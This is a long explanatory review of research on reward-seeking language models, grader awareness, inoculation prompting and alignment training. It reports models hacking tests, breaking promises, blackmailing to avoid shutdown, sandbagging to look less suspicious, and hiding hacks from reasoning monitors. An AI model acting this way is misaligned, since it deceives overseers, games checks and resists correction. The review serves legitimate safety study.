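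Rewarding approved steps, as the step score does, can also restrict a learner. A model that found a different, correct way to solve a problem would lose reward for every calculation that was not in the reference solution. The tests used the same kind of problem as the training, so they measured task success but not whether the model could solve problems when the usual method no longer worked.

Answer-only rewards can sometimes teach a model about steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses models that write out their thoughts before judging whether a solution is right. The argument rests on a relation of this kind:

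information about steps ≥ information about outcome − H(outcome | steps)

H is again entropy, here the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know which steps are correct. If the correctness of the steps determines the outcome, thoughts that predict the outcome must contain information about which steps are correct. If bad steps often lead to success, the last term is large and the guarantee no longer holds.

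*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that when an agent acts in the world, rewarding only the final state leaves the steps in between unconstrained. The agent may call a search tool because the task requires it, then ignore the results and guess.

Learning from outcomes alone can also take far more experience than learning from a reward at each step. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) construct a two-step problem whose reward depends on d unknown numbers. The number of attempts needed grows roughly as d² if the agent receives a reward for each step, but exponentially in d if it receives only the total. They also prove that outcomes are enough for efficient learning under other conditions. Their results cover how much experience an agent needs to learn a good policy in one environment, but not how that policy behaves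 in another.

Scoring steps doesn't by itself shorten the agent's horizon. In MONA's programming and loan tasks, the agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning received a score for each step and still learned multi-step hacks, because later rewards also reinforced their earlier steps. A step score also doesn't necessarily express anyone's judgement of the step. *Attention as a Compass* (2025) belongs to a line of work that estimates step scores by sampling, in which a program completes a solution several times from a given step and the outcomes determine the score. This can work well in mathematics, where a program can check the answer. If such scores were used as approval in MONA, the approval would depend on outcomes, which Farquhar and colleagues warn against.

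### When looking further ahead helps

Kermitbot got round its obstacle most often with a long horizon, while the agents in Camera Dropbox behaved as intended with a short one. Both results arise because a long horizon lets later rewards reinforce earlier steps. This helps when the later reward is for something the trainer wants, such as reaching the water, but it leads the agent to exploit a later reward that is wrong, such as the extra point for a second box.

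A far-sighted overseer can make up for some of a short-sighted agent's lack of foresight, but only for courses of action whose value she can recognise. Judging actions after seeing their outcomes can correct her mistaken expectations, but it makes her depend on how those outcomes are measured. Scoring each step makes the feedback more detailed, with effects that depend on where the scores come from and whether the agent also counts later rewards.

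No experiment with MONA, hindsight or step scores repeats Kermitbot's test. Repeating it in Camera Dropbox would mean training an agent with MONA, then closing its usual path to the hole and giving the agent no further approval. An agent that still pushed in exactly one box by another path would have learned more than a set of approved steps.

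## Language models that learn what the grader rewards

A robot trained by key presses may aim for the presses themselves, and a MONA agent may aim for its overseer's approval. Kermitbot represented its trainer only as a set of predicted key presses, but a language model has been trained on text about graders, tests and rewards before anyone starts to reward it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Under this definition, an agent can score highly without reward-seeking. For example, an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to go round in circles hitting targets for points instead of finishing the race, but it had no concept of a grader.

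Researchers from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research asked an unreleased version of o3, a reasoning model OpenAI launched in 2025, for a random odd number. The prompt also contained data, apparently left there by accident, about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

### Whether training should produce reward-seekers

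There is a good argument that a trained agent need not come to care about reward. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The training algorithm strengthens the computations that led to the press, which were probably about things like recognising rubbish and picking it up. It has never strengthened a decision aimed at getting the button pressed, so if the robot later finds out about the button, that gives it no reason to press it. A robot that cared about tidying might even avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of tidying.

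On this view, reward shapes an agent's habits and interests without becoming its goal. Training selects for high reward, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with high reward, such as a clean floor. Similarly, natural selection favoured animals that passed on their genes, and produced animals that seek food and company.

The argument is weaker for language models, because they may reason about reward from the start of reinforcement learning, whereas the robot could hardly have done so before it learned that reward existed. If a language model tries to guess what the tests check and then scores well, training strengthens the guessing too.

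Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) builds on a more general account, the behavioural selection model. This model treats an AI system as a mixture of motives that gain or lose influence according to the behaviour they cause. If two motives cause the same behaviour in training, they receive the same reward, so training on that reward cannot strengthen one relative to the other.

Suppose a model trains on 1,000 programming tasks, and in 20 of them the automatic tests are wrong. A model that always writes what the user wanted scores 980. At least three other kinds of model could score 1,000:

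- A reward-seeker works out what will pass the tests and writes that.
- A schemer has some unrelated long-term aim, and scores well so that its developers will keep it and put it to use.
- A model with a patchwork of habits has one for every kind of task, including a habit of copying the expected answer when a test looks wrong.

If the developers repaired the 20 tests, the model that served the user would also score 1,000, but the other three models' scores would not fall.

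Something other than reward must therefore determine which of them training produces. The patchwork does badly on new kinds of task for which it has no habit, while the reward-seeker can work out what to do. The schemer must also reason that it should score well only as long as this serves its aim. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, suggests that this reasoning may fade if training never requires it, which would leave a reward-seeker. These considerations concern which motive is more plausible, and Redwood Research stresses that it is far from certain that any such motive will arise.

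Other motives are closely related to reward-seeking. An agent might care about the total reward for its current episode, or only about the return that follows its current action. Developers usually give a language model one reward at the end of a task. Without discounting, the return after every action then equals the reward for the whole episode, so the two motives lead to the same behaviour. A third motive is to keep influencing what the AI does after training, even if that means getting less reward.

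Redwood Research describes an "honest test" that could reveal some of these motives. Developers offer the model full control of its own reward on an isolated computer and truthfully tell it what they are doing. A model that cares only about its current reward should set it to the maximum, even if it expects the developers to withdraw the model afterwards, whereas one that wants lasting influence should leave the reward alone. However, the model may not believe the offer, and training models to pass the test might teach them to distrust the offer or to seek influence instead.

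### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Language models sometimes mention graders in their written reasoning, but that reasoning is an unreliable guide to why they act. On tests designed to tempt them, two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of runs and acted to satisfy it in 39–42%. When the prompt states the grader's preference, a capable model may also recognise the test. GPT-5.5 did so in one example and wrote its code in the style that users preferred. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore consider such prompts an unreliable measurement in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same research.

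The researchers change the model's beliefs by training it further to predict the text of thousands of invented documents. A language model writes these documents, which include news articles, internal memos and academic papers, and all of them take some false claim for granted. The documents describe only what people or graders prefer. If they described AI systems acting on those preferences, the model might simply imitate them.

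Most of the claims concerned choices in Python code that don't affect whether a program works. One was whether to build a list with a loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension. The other two were whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether to handle errors or let the program stop.

At first, the researchers trained the model on documents that changed its beliefs about one party at a time. This did not show whom the model was trying to please, even for models they had trained to please a particular party, because the behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. For example, they trained a model that aimed to please OpenAI's leadership on documents about a fictional European law that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and it used comprehensions.

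The same problem arises on the map with five places. If we tell the robot that its trainer now approves of the long route, a robot that cares about her goal may take her approval as evidence of what she wants. To distinguish it from the approval-seeking robot, we would have to tell the robot that the person pressing the button approves of one route while the person who built it wants the other.

Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model on documents that set two parties against each other. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers some feature f and the developer prefers its opposite, while in the other copy's documents the preferences are reversed. Each copy then writes programs, and R is the share of them that contain f. The measure is the log-odds gap:

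Δ = logit R(grader prefers f) − logit R(developer prefers f)

where logit R = ln( R / (1 − R) ).

If 80% of the first copy's programs use comprehensions and 20% of the second copy's do, the odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 4. Their ratio is 16, so Δ is ln 16, or about 2.8. Δ is 0 if the documents make no difference and negative if the model follows the developer.

The logarithm matters for features that a model nearly always or nearly never uses. A model that already uses comprehensions 90% of the time has little room to use them more. Rates of 90% and 99% differ by only 9 percentage points, but the odds differ by a factor of 11 and Δ is about 2.4. The measure can exaggerate trivial differences near 0% or 100%, so the researchers checked their main result with plain percentages and found the same trend.

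### Models with a known loyalty

To test whether the gap identifies the party a model is trying to please, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party. They first put the original model in situations where users, a grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted different things, and told it to serve one of the three. They kept the runs in which it did, rewrote its reasoning to remove any mention of the instruction, and trained one copy on each party's runs.

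On short programming tasks, each of the three models favoured the party it was built to please. When documents set the grader against users, for example, the model built to please graders changed how often it used comprehensions by 81 percentage points. Across four kinds of coding task, only the model built to please users failed, leaning slightly towards the grader on three of them. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and the user-pleasing model had learned its intended preference least well, but it had still moved towards users compared with the original. The method therefore seems better at detecting a change in a model than at establishing which party the model ultimately serves.

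Training on the documents was meant to change only the models' beliefs, but it also weakened the motives it was supposed to measure. Before this training, the three models acted for their own party in 67–72% of a separate set of conflicts. Afterwards, they did so in 37–46%, although each still favoured its own party about three times as often as either of the other two.

### How o3 changed during reinforcement learning

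Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four o3 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. These checkpoints came from a run that was intended to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that the public used.

The most striking result concerns honesty. One set of documents claimed that OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while its leadership demanded honesty, and the other set claimed the reverse. In the test, the model needs a particular file-editing tool to finish a programming task. Its supervisor will grant access only if it promises never to use the tool. These are the rates at which the model made the promise and then broke it:

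| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader about doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by 68 at the late one. A second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a report to regulators, showed the same pattern.

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it was exposed to any of the documents, so the 87% does not mean that they made the model dishonest. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced the rate to well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect this is because so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent in general. The difference between the two columns is therefore more informative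 than any single rate. The 9% is also less reassuring than it looks, because those documents said that the leadership wanted the task finished, and the late checkpoint followed the grader in both cases.

To study choices of coding style, the researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three features and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. They tested the copies on 14 kinds of coding task. Ten tempted the model to misbehave, for example by disabling a monitor, but the researchers looked only at the style of the code.

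On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, whichever party opposed it in the documents. Højmark and colleagues estimated the probability of this growth at 1.000, to three decimal places, for each of the three pairings. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, so it is unlikely that the later checkpoints had just become more responsive to anyone's preferences.

The trend varied between tasks. On a standard set of programming exercises, the probability that the gap had grown was only between 0.60 and 0.81. On tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank. The probabilities account only for chance variation between programs, because the researchers trained each copy just once. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the rates stayed within 6 points of each other, but the five runs shared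 more than 80% of their documents.

These results all come from one training run of one model, and mostly from short coding tasks. A grader may also just be more natural than a company's leadership to think about while programming. Højmark and colleagues suggest setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely connected with code, but have not done so.

### Siding with the grader or forgetting the developer

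A model can act on the documents only if it recalls them. All four checkpoints answered well when asked directly what each party preferred, but the later ones mentioned the documents more often while programming. On the ten tasks with a temptation, the share of the longest stretches of reasoning that mentioned the documents rose from about 1% to 11%. On the other four tasks, when the models recalled something from the documents, it was almost always the grader's preference.

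This leaves two explanations for the gap. The model may fail to recall what the leadership wants, or it may recall it and act against it. In one run, the late checkpoint recalled that the grader liked single quotation marks, never mentioned that the leadership wanted double ones, and used single ones, so it may not have been choosing between the two. In a run of the honesty test, however, the same checkpoint recalled the leadership's rule against breaking commitments, described its own plan as "explicit deception", and went ahead. The researchers picked both examples by hand, so the examples do not show how common each kind is.

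To check whether better recall explained the trend, Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only runs that recalled the documents correctly. The gap in favour of the grader still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each pairing. But the filter left very little to compare, keeping at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's runs on each of the ten added tasks. It also accepted runs that recalled the grader's preference and left out the other party's, so the check cannot show whether recall explains the trend.

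A model's poor recall may be a sign of whom it is trying to please. The model built to please OpenAI's leadership correctly stated what European law preferred only 27% of the time when its training documents gave the law and the leadership conflicting preferences. When the researchers trained it only on the documents about the law, its answers were almost always correct. When they looked more closely at the failures, they found that 18% of its answers recalled both preferences but still gave the leadership's.

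The distinction could affect which remedy works. If a model follows the grader because it doesn't recall any other goal, reminding it of what its developer wants might be enough. The model would need a different remedy if it already recalls what the developer wants and still follows the grader.

### Training that rewards cheating

A further experiment used two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks by rewarding any solution that passed the automatic tests. Both had learned to edit the files that contained the tests. If this was only a narrow habit, with no concern for graders behind it, documents about a grader's preferences in Python style should have affected these models no more than they affected the same models before that training.

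The table gives the average gap in favour of the grader for comprehensions, in percentage points, on short programming tasks.

| Model | Original | After training that rewarded cheating |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

The documents never mentioned the tricks that the models had learned, so the effect must have gone beyond those tricks. Redwood Research already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to cheat more thoroughly than Kimi K2.5, which is consistent with its larger change. The documents were about OpenAI, and Kimi K2.5 was made by Moonshot AI, so its gap may be smaller partly because OpenAI's graders were less relevant to it.

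A routine check on gpt-oss-120b produced another sign that it had learned more than a habit. After training on the documents, it almost never edited the test files. Yet it still passed a test that no honest program could pass in 39% of runs, compared with 16% for the original model, usually by writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer. It reached the same result by another method, much as a robot that has learned a goal will take another route. (The next section discusses whether such training also leads to misbehaviour unrelated to tests.)

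Anthropic had shown earlier, in 2025, that a model can use what it knows about a grader in cases it has never practised. Its researchers used invented documents to teach a model about biases in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited biases that it had only learned about from the documents. Four teams who knew nothing of this training investigated the model, and three discovered its objective.

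Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have since released a similar model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* so that others can test detection methods. Because the researchers created this objective on purpose, the work shows that a model can have it, but not how often ordinary training produces it.

### Signs inside newer models

Anthropic has looked for awareness of graders in its models' internal activity and has described the results in system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. Højmark and colleagues summarise two system cards from 2026. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes. In some of these episodes, neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

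Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may think about how someone will score its answer and still do what the user asked. The findings for Claude Fable 5 go beyond such awareness. Its internal activity differed between training tasks that were easy to exploit and those that were hard to exploit, and this difference grew as training went on. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed, so the representation was affecting what the model did. The model also earned less reward, but this is harder to interpret because interfering with a model's internal activity can also make it less capable.

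Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives an example of the model covering up wrongdoing. The model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, concealed that it had seen them, and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". If it had been choosing its answer only to get a high score, regardless of who might check, it would have submitted the perfect solution.

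METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. This is clear evidence of reward hacking, but METR did not change the model's beliefs about the grader, so the evidence does not show how general the motive was.

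### Why more training may not remove it

Adding training examples in which a misleading cue conflicts with the goal is the usual remedy, but it does little against reward-seeking. In that case the cue is the grader's judgement, which also determines the reward in every new example, so following the cue is still rewarded.

Developers can penalise the misbehaviour they notice, but the model may learn only that graders now check for it in that kind of situation. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, training a model not to scheme generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. Redwood Research warns that selecting against visible reward-seekers could favour models that want lasting influence, because those models have a reason to stay unnoticed.

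Højmark and colleagues hope developers will use their measurement during training, because a sudden rise in the gap might indicate that a grader has begun to reward something the developers don't want. The measurement depends on models continuing to treat the invented documents as real. The researchers searched the reasoning from about 80,000 runs for doubts about the documents and found one case, but some doubts might not appear in the written reasoning.

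A small gap would also be hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training procedure many times before the method worked reliably. If a new model showed no gap, they would not know whether the grader had no influence on its behaviour or the training had failed to teach it what the documents said.

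## Training on approved answers compared with training on reasons

If a robot understood English, its trainer could explain that she wants it at G because the charger is there, and it would know what to do when the door shut. Developers of language models can give reasons like this by training a model on text that explains why some behaviour is better, as well as scoring the model's own behaviour.

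Such text shows or states what is right, so it isn't evaluative feedback. If it works better than scores, that may simply be because it contains more information.

### Near-copies of the test, and advice

In 2025, Anthropic reported that leading AI models sometimes seriously misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how the company tried to train this behaviour out of Claude. They found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, on average, in three scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

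To fix this, the researchers generated many similar scenarios and kept about 10,000 responses in which the model resisted temptation. Training Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate these responses reduced the rate only to 15%, although every example showed the right decision.

They then generated new responses with an extra instruction, for example to be transparent and leave important decisions to humans, and deleted the instruction before training. The model again resisted temptation, but it now wrote more about its values and reasons. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%.

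In a third set of examples, which was much less like the test, the user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. In one, a security engineer for a power grid asks what automated defences should be able to do without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold and suggests first finding out why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the three scenarios |
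|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, right decision | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, right decision, fuller reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit for many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the test did not improve its results, and the model trained on advice did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a public model, had trained on scenarios like the test and almost never resorted to blackmail on the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods.

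The experiments don't isolate the effect of the reasons. As the last step in preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Both versions were advice, so the format alone had very little effect. But the rewriting may have improved Claude's recommendations as well as its explanations.

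The 15% and 3% results are easier to compare, because the model resisted temptation in both sets of examples. But the extra instruction could also have changed other things the model did, such as whether it raised its concerns openly. Kutasov and colleagues also report that the same scenarios had similar effects when they used them in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards. The content of the training may therefore matter more than whether the model learns by imitation or from scores.

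### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4 misbehaved because its safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. They suggest that in an unfamiliar situation, it fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, which included science fiction about dangerous AIs. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

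They therefore tried to change how the model expected AIs to behave. They took a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and trained it further on documents about the constitution that Claude had written as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. They also included stories about AIs that behave well, none written to resemble the test scenarios. Finally, they gave the model a small amount of general chat training.

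Training on a large collection of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures cover only blackmail and come from models with less training, so they aren't comparable with the table. In another comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories showed an AI character calmly handling ordinary difficult conversations. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether these psychological skills mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

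The models that recalled the constitution better also resorted to blackmail less, so they had probably done more than memorise it. However, the models, even Claude Opus 4.5, gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, which suggests that their learning was incomplete.

The benefits lasted when the researchers then trained the models by reinforcement learning in environments meant to teach harmlessness. Training with scores also worked better when the situations were more varied. In one experiment, the researchers added descriptions of tools the model never needed and more varied developer instructions, but left the users' requests unchanged. Misbehaviour in the test scenarios then fell somewhat faster, although the training included no extra reasons.

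Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that documents or advice would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

### Penalising the reasoning itself

In these experiments, the reasons were part of the text that the model learned to produce or predict. Scoring the private reasoning that a model writes before it answers is riskier, and Google avoids it. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) illustrate why with a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning.

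Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, found that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, but features of the solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks in which the model did not mention what it was doing rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

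As a rough illustration, suppose the model hacked 100 tasks at the start, 11 of them silently, and that the 26% rise in suspicious features reflects 26% more hacks. At the end it would hack 126 tasks, 46 of them silently. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while hacks it discussed openly would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

This is an unusually clear case of an agent learning the scored behaviour. The model could avoid the penalty either by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about it, and only the second let it keep the reward from cheating. The loan agent that hid its use of nationality had the same incentive.

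For comparison, Google did a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and the model wrote about hacking at roughly the same rate throughout. So the penalty probably caused the silence. Both runs were small, and neither contributed to any public model. They also don't show that the model was trying to hide anything, because training could have weakened its habit of mentioning hacks without giving it that aim.

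### What an approved act implies about the model

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that some models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. This other misconduct spread much less when the researchers told the models during training that cheating was allowed, even though the reward still favoured cheating. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting.

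*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments that show even more clearly why permission might matter. When researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes that nobody had asked for, the model also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice. A second set of training examples contained the same faulty code, but the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on these examples did not show the broader misbehaviour in standard tests.

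The answers were identical in the two sets, so the difference must have come from what they implied about the assistant giving them. To see how this could work, suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can play either a careful assistant or a malicious one. The careful one adds an unrequested security hole to 1 program in 100, and the malicious one to 50 in 100. Each program with an unrequested hole multiplies the odds in favour of the malicious assistant by 50. If a teacher asks for the hole and both assistants would add it 90% of the time, the odds stay the same.

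Neural networks do not literally carry out this calculation, but training does have to make the approved answer more likely, and it needs to change the network less when the prompt already makes that answer likely. People infer a teacher's intentions from her praise, and a language model's training seems to draw on a similar inference about what sort of assistant would give the approved answer.

The same idea can work in the opposite direction. One of the instructions Kutasov and colleagues tried was for the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. They report that placing this instruction before well-behaved answers in training reduced misbehaviour further. Good behaviour despite such an instruction is presumably better evidence of what the assistant is like than good behaviour that someone asked for.

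So two trainers can reward the same act and produce different agents. On the five-place map, approving a step taught the robot about that step and perhaps about the goal. Approving a language model's answer can also affect what sort of character the model plays in other situations.

### Misbehaviour that returns with the right prompt

Inoculation prompting may leave the misbehaviour in the model but tie it to particular prompts. Dubiński and colleagues retested models trained on the faulty code for teaching, using unrelated questions with added wording about preparing class materials. GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers to these 7.1% of the time, but almost never did so in the standard test. Models trained on secure code stayed close to zero with or without the added wording. In GPT-4o, the effect was barely visible, at 0.3%.

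Another experiment mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 harmless-looking answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as the name of his favourite composer. A model trained on them called itself Hitler in 31% of its answers when the question used the unusual format from training. As a remedy, the researchers trained ten models with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When tested without the instruction, seven of these models called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time. When the researchers restored the instruction, the nine models in which the remedy had worked did so nearly 100% of the time.

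More worryingly, some of the models also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters. They had apparently learned to react more to the instruction's wording than to its meaning. A differently worded inoculation prompt worked much better, so the size of the problem is hard to predict.

Two later papers found similar patterns. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a model learned to associate misbehaviour with an invented "quarantine" token, and prompts that merely resembled the training prompt increased misbehaviour. Negating the prompt often failed to prevent this, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that brought back more of the misbehaviour also put the model into an internal state closer to the one the inoculation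 prompt produced.

Most of these experiments trained models to imitate text that another model had written. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, which may reduce the problem. To approximate this, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers that it had written itself under an inoculation prompt. When given that prompt again, the model gave harmful answers to other questions 12% of the time, compared with 22% after training on another model's answers. It no longer gave any harmful answers under prompts with similar wording or the opposite meaning. Using a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially, but not Qwen3-32B.

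Further training on good behaviour has the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on unrequested faulty code and trained it further on 10,000 ordinary helpful and harmless conversations. The model then passed the standard test, but when they asked it to format its answers as Python code, it gave harmful answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without that request. The rate is low, and they think all these remedies may be worthwhile, but they worry that a developer who runs only the standard test will think the misbehaviour has gone.

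### How training can select a narrow rule

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately built models that behave well only where they have trained. They treat a model as a mixture of several policies:

π(y | x) = w₁π₁(y | x) + w₂π₂(y | x) + …

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and each weight w is the probability that the model uses its policy. Training might then change only these weights and not the policies themselves.

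To test this, they taught a small open model, Gemma 3 1B, to play two characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions correctly if they begin with "Distribution: A" and refuses if they begin with "Distribution: B". Bob does the reverse. At first the model played each character about half the time and answered 40% of the questions correctly under either label.

The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. The model came to play Alice every time, and its accuracy on A rose to 63%. Its accuracy on B fell to zero, although the questions were the same apart from the label. Rewarding correct answers on B instead produced a model that always played Bob and failed on A. The model still had the ability to answer, but training had selected a policy that did not use it.

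In a version with six labels, the model learned 20 policies, each of which answered questions under three of the labels. Rewarding answers under A, D and F raised accuracy to about 60% under those labels and reduced it to zero under the other three. In another version, the labels were years, and each policy answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026. Training on 2025 and then on 2026 improved results for each year in turn, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero.

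The researchers built these failures into the setup, which makes them less surprising. None of the policies answered questions labelled 2027, so training could not select one that did. A real model might also contain a policy that answers every question, and that policy would earn as much reward on A as Alice does.

A theoretical result in the same paper suggests what would happen then. Suppose each weight is proportional to e^η, where η is an adjustable number for that policy. Training by gradient ascent changes it at the rate

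w × (r − r̄)

where r is the policy's average reward and r̄ is the average for the whole mixture. Take three policies with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, and let the first earn 0 and the other two earn 1. The average is 0.5, so η falls at a rate of 0.25 for the first policy and rises at 0.15 and 0.10 for the others. The second policy pulls further ahead of the third, although their rewards are equal.

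This adds to the behavioural selection model, because here equal reward still increases any lead one policy already has. If the narrow rule starts with a higher weight than the general one, it will end up further ahead. The texts a model is trained on before it receives any scores could therefore matter, which fits Kutasov and colleagues' finding that documents and stories continued to help after reinforcement learning.

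Narrow rules could also explain why training on near-copies of the test didn't improve the audit results. A model that behaves well only when it recognises an obvious temptation would pass the blackmail test and fail elsewhere. Barzdukas and colleagues show that this pattern is possible, but their experiments are too artificial to show that it occurred in Claude.

### How far the training of character carries over

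Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, gave a less hopeful assessment in December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious kind of alignment training did not carry over to their audits. They found that some other kinds carried over further, mainly in experiments on older and smaller Claude models, but this doesn't imply that those kinds work everywhere. The interpretability team's remark is a general judgement in a statement of research plans, so it includes no rate to compare with the fall from 22% to 1%.

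Later events are a reason not to read too much into that drop. Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, yet Lindsey mentions recent cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Some of this may come from training that rewarded finishing a task by any means, a problem that Kutasov and colleagues never expected training on documents and advice to fix.

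There is also evidence that fixes for a known failure can work beyond the tests and models used to develop them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These tests measured the failure that each method targeted, so they don't show whether a model would behave well in situations that encourage a different failure.

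Checking this is becoming harder, because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, and training can make them less open in the reasoning they do write down. A useful next experiment would combine the methods of Kutasov and Dubiński by training one model on near-copies of a test and another on advice, then adding cues from the original misbehaviour to unrelated questions. If only the first model misbehaved again, that would be much stronger evidence that learning the reasons had changed more than the second model's behaviour in familiar situations.
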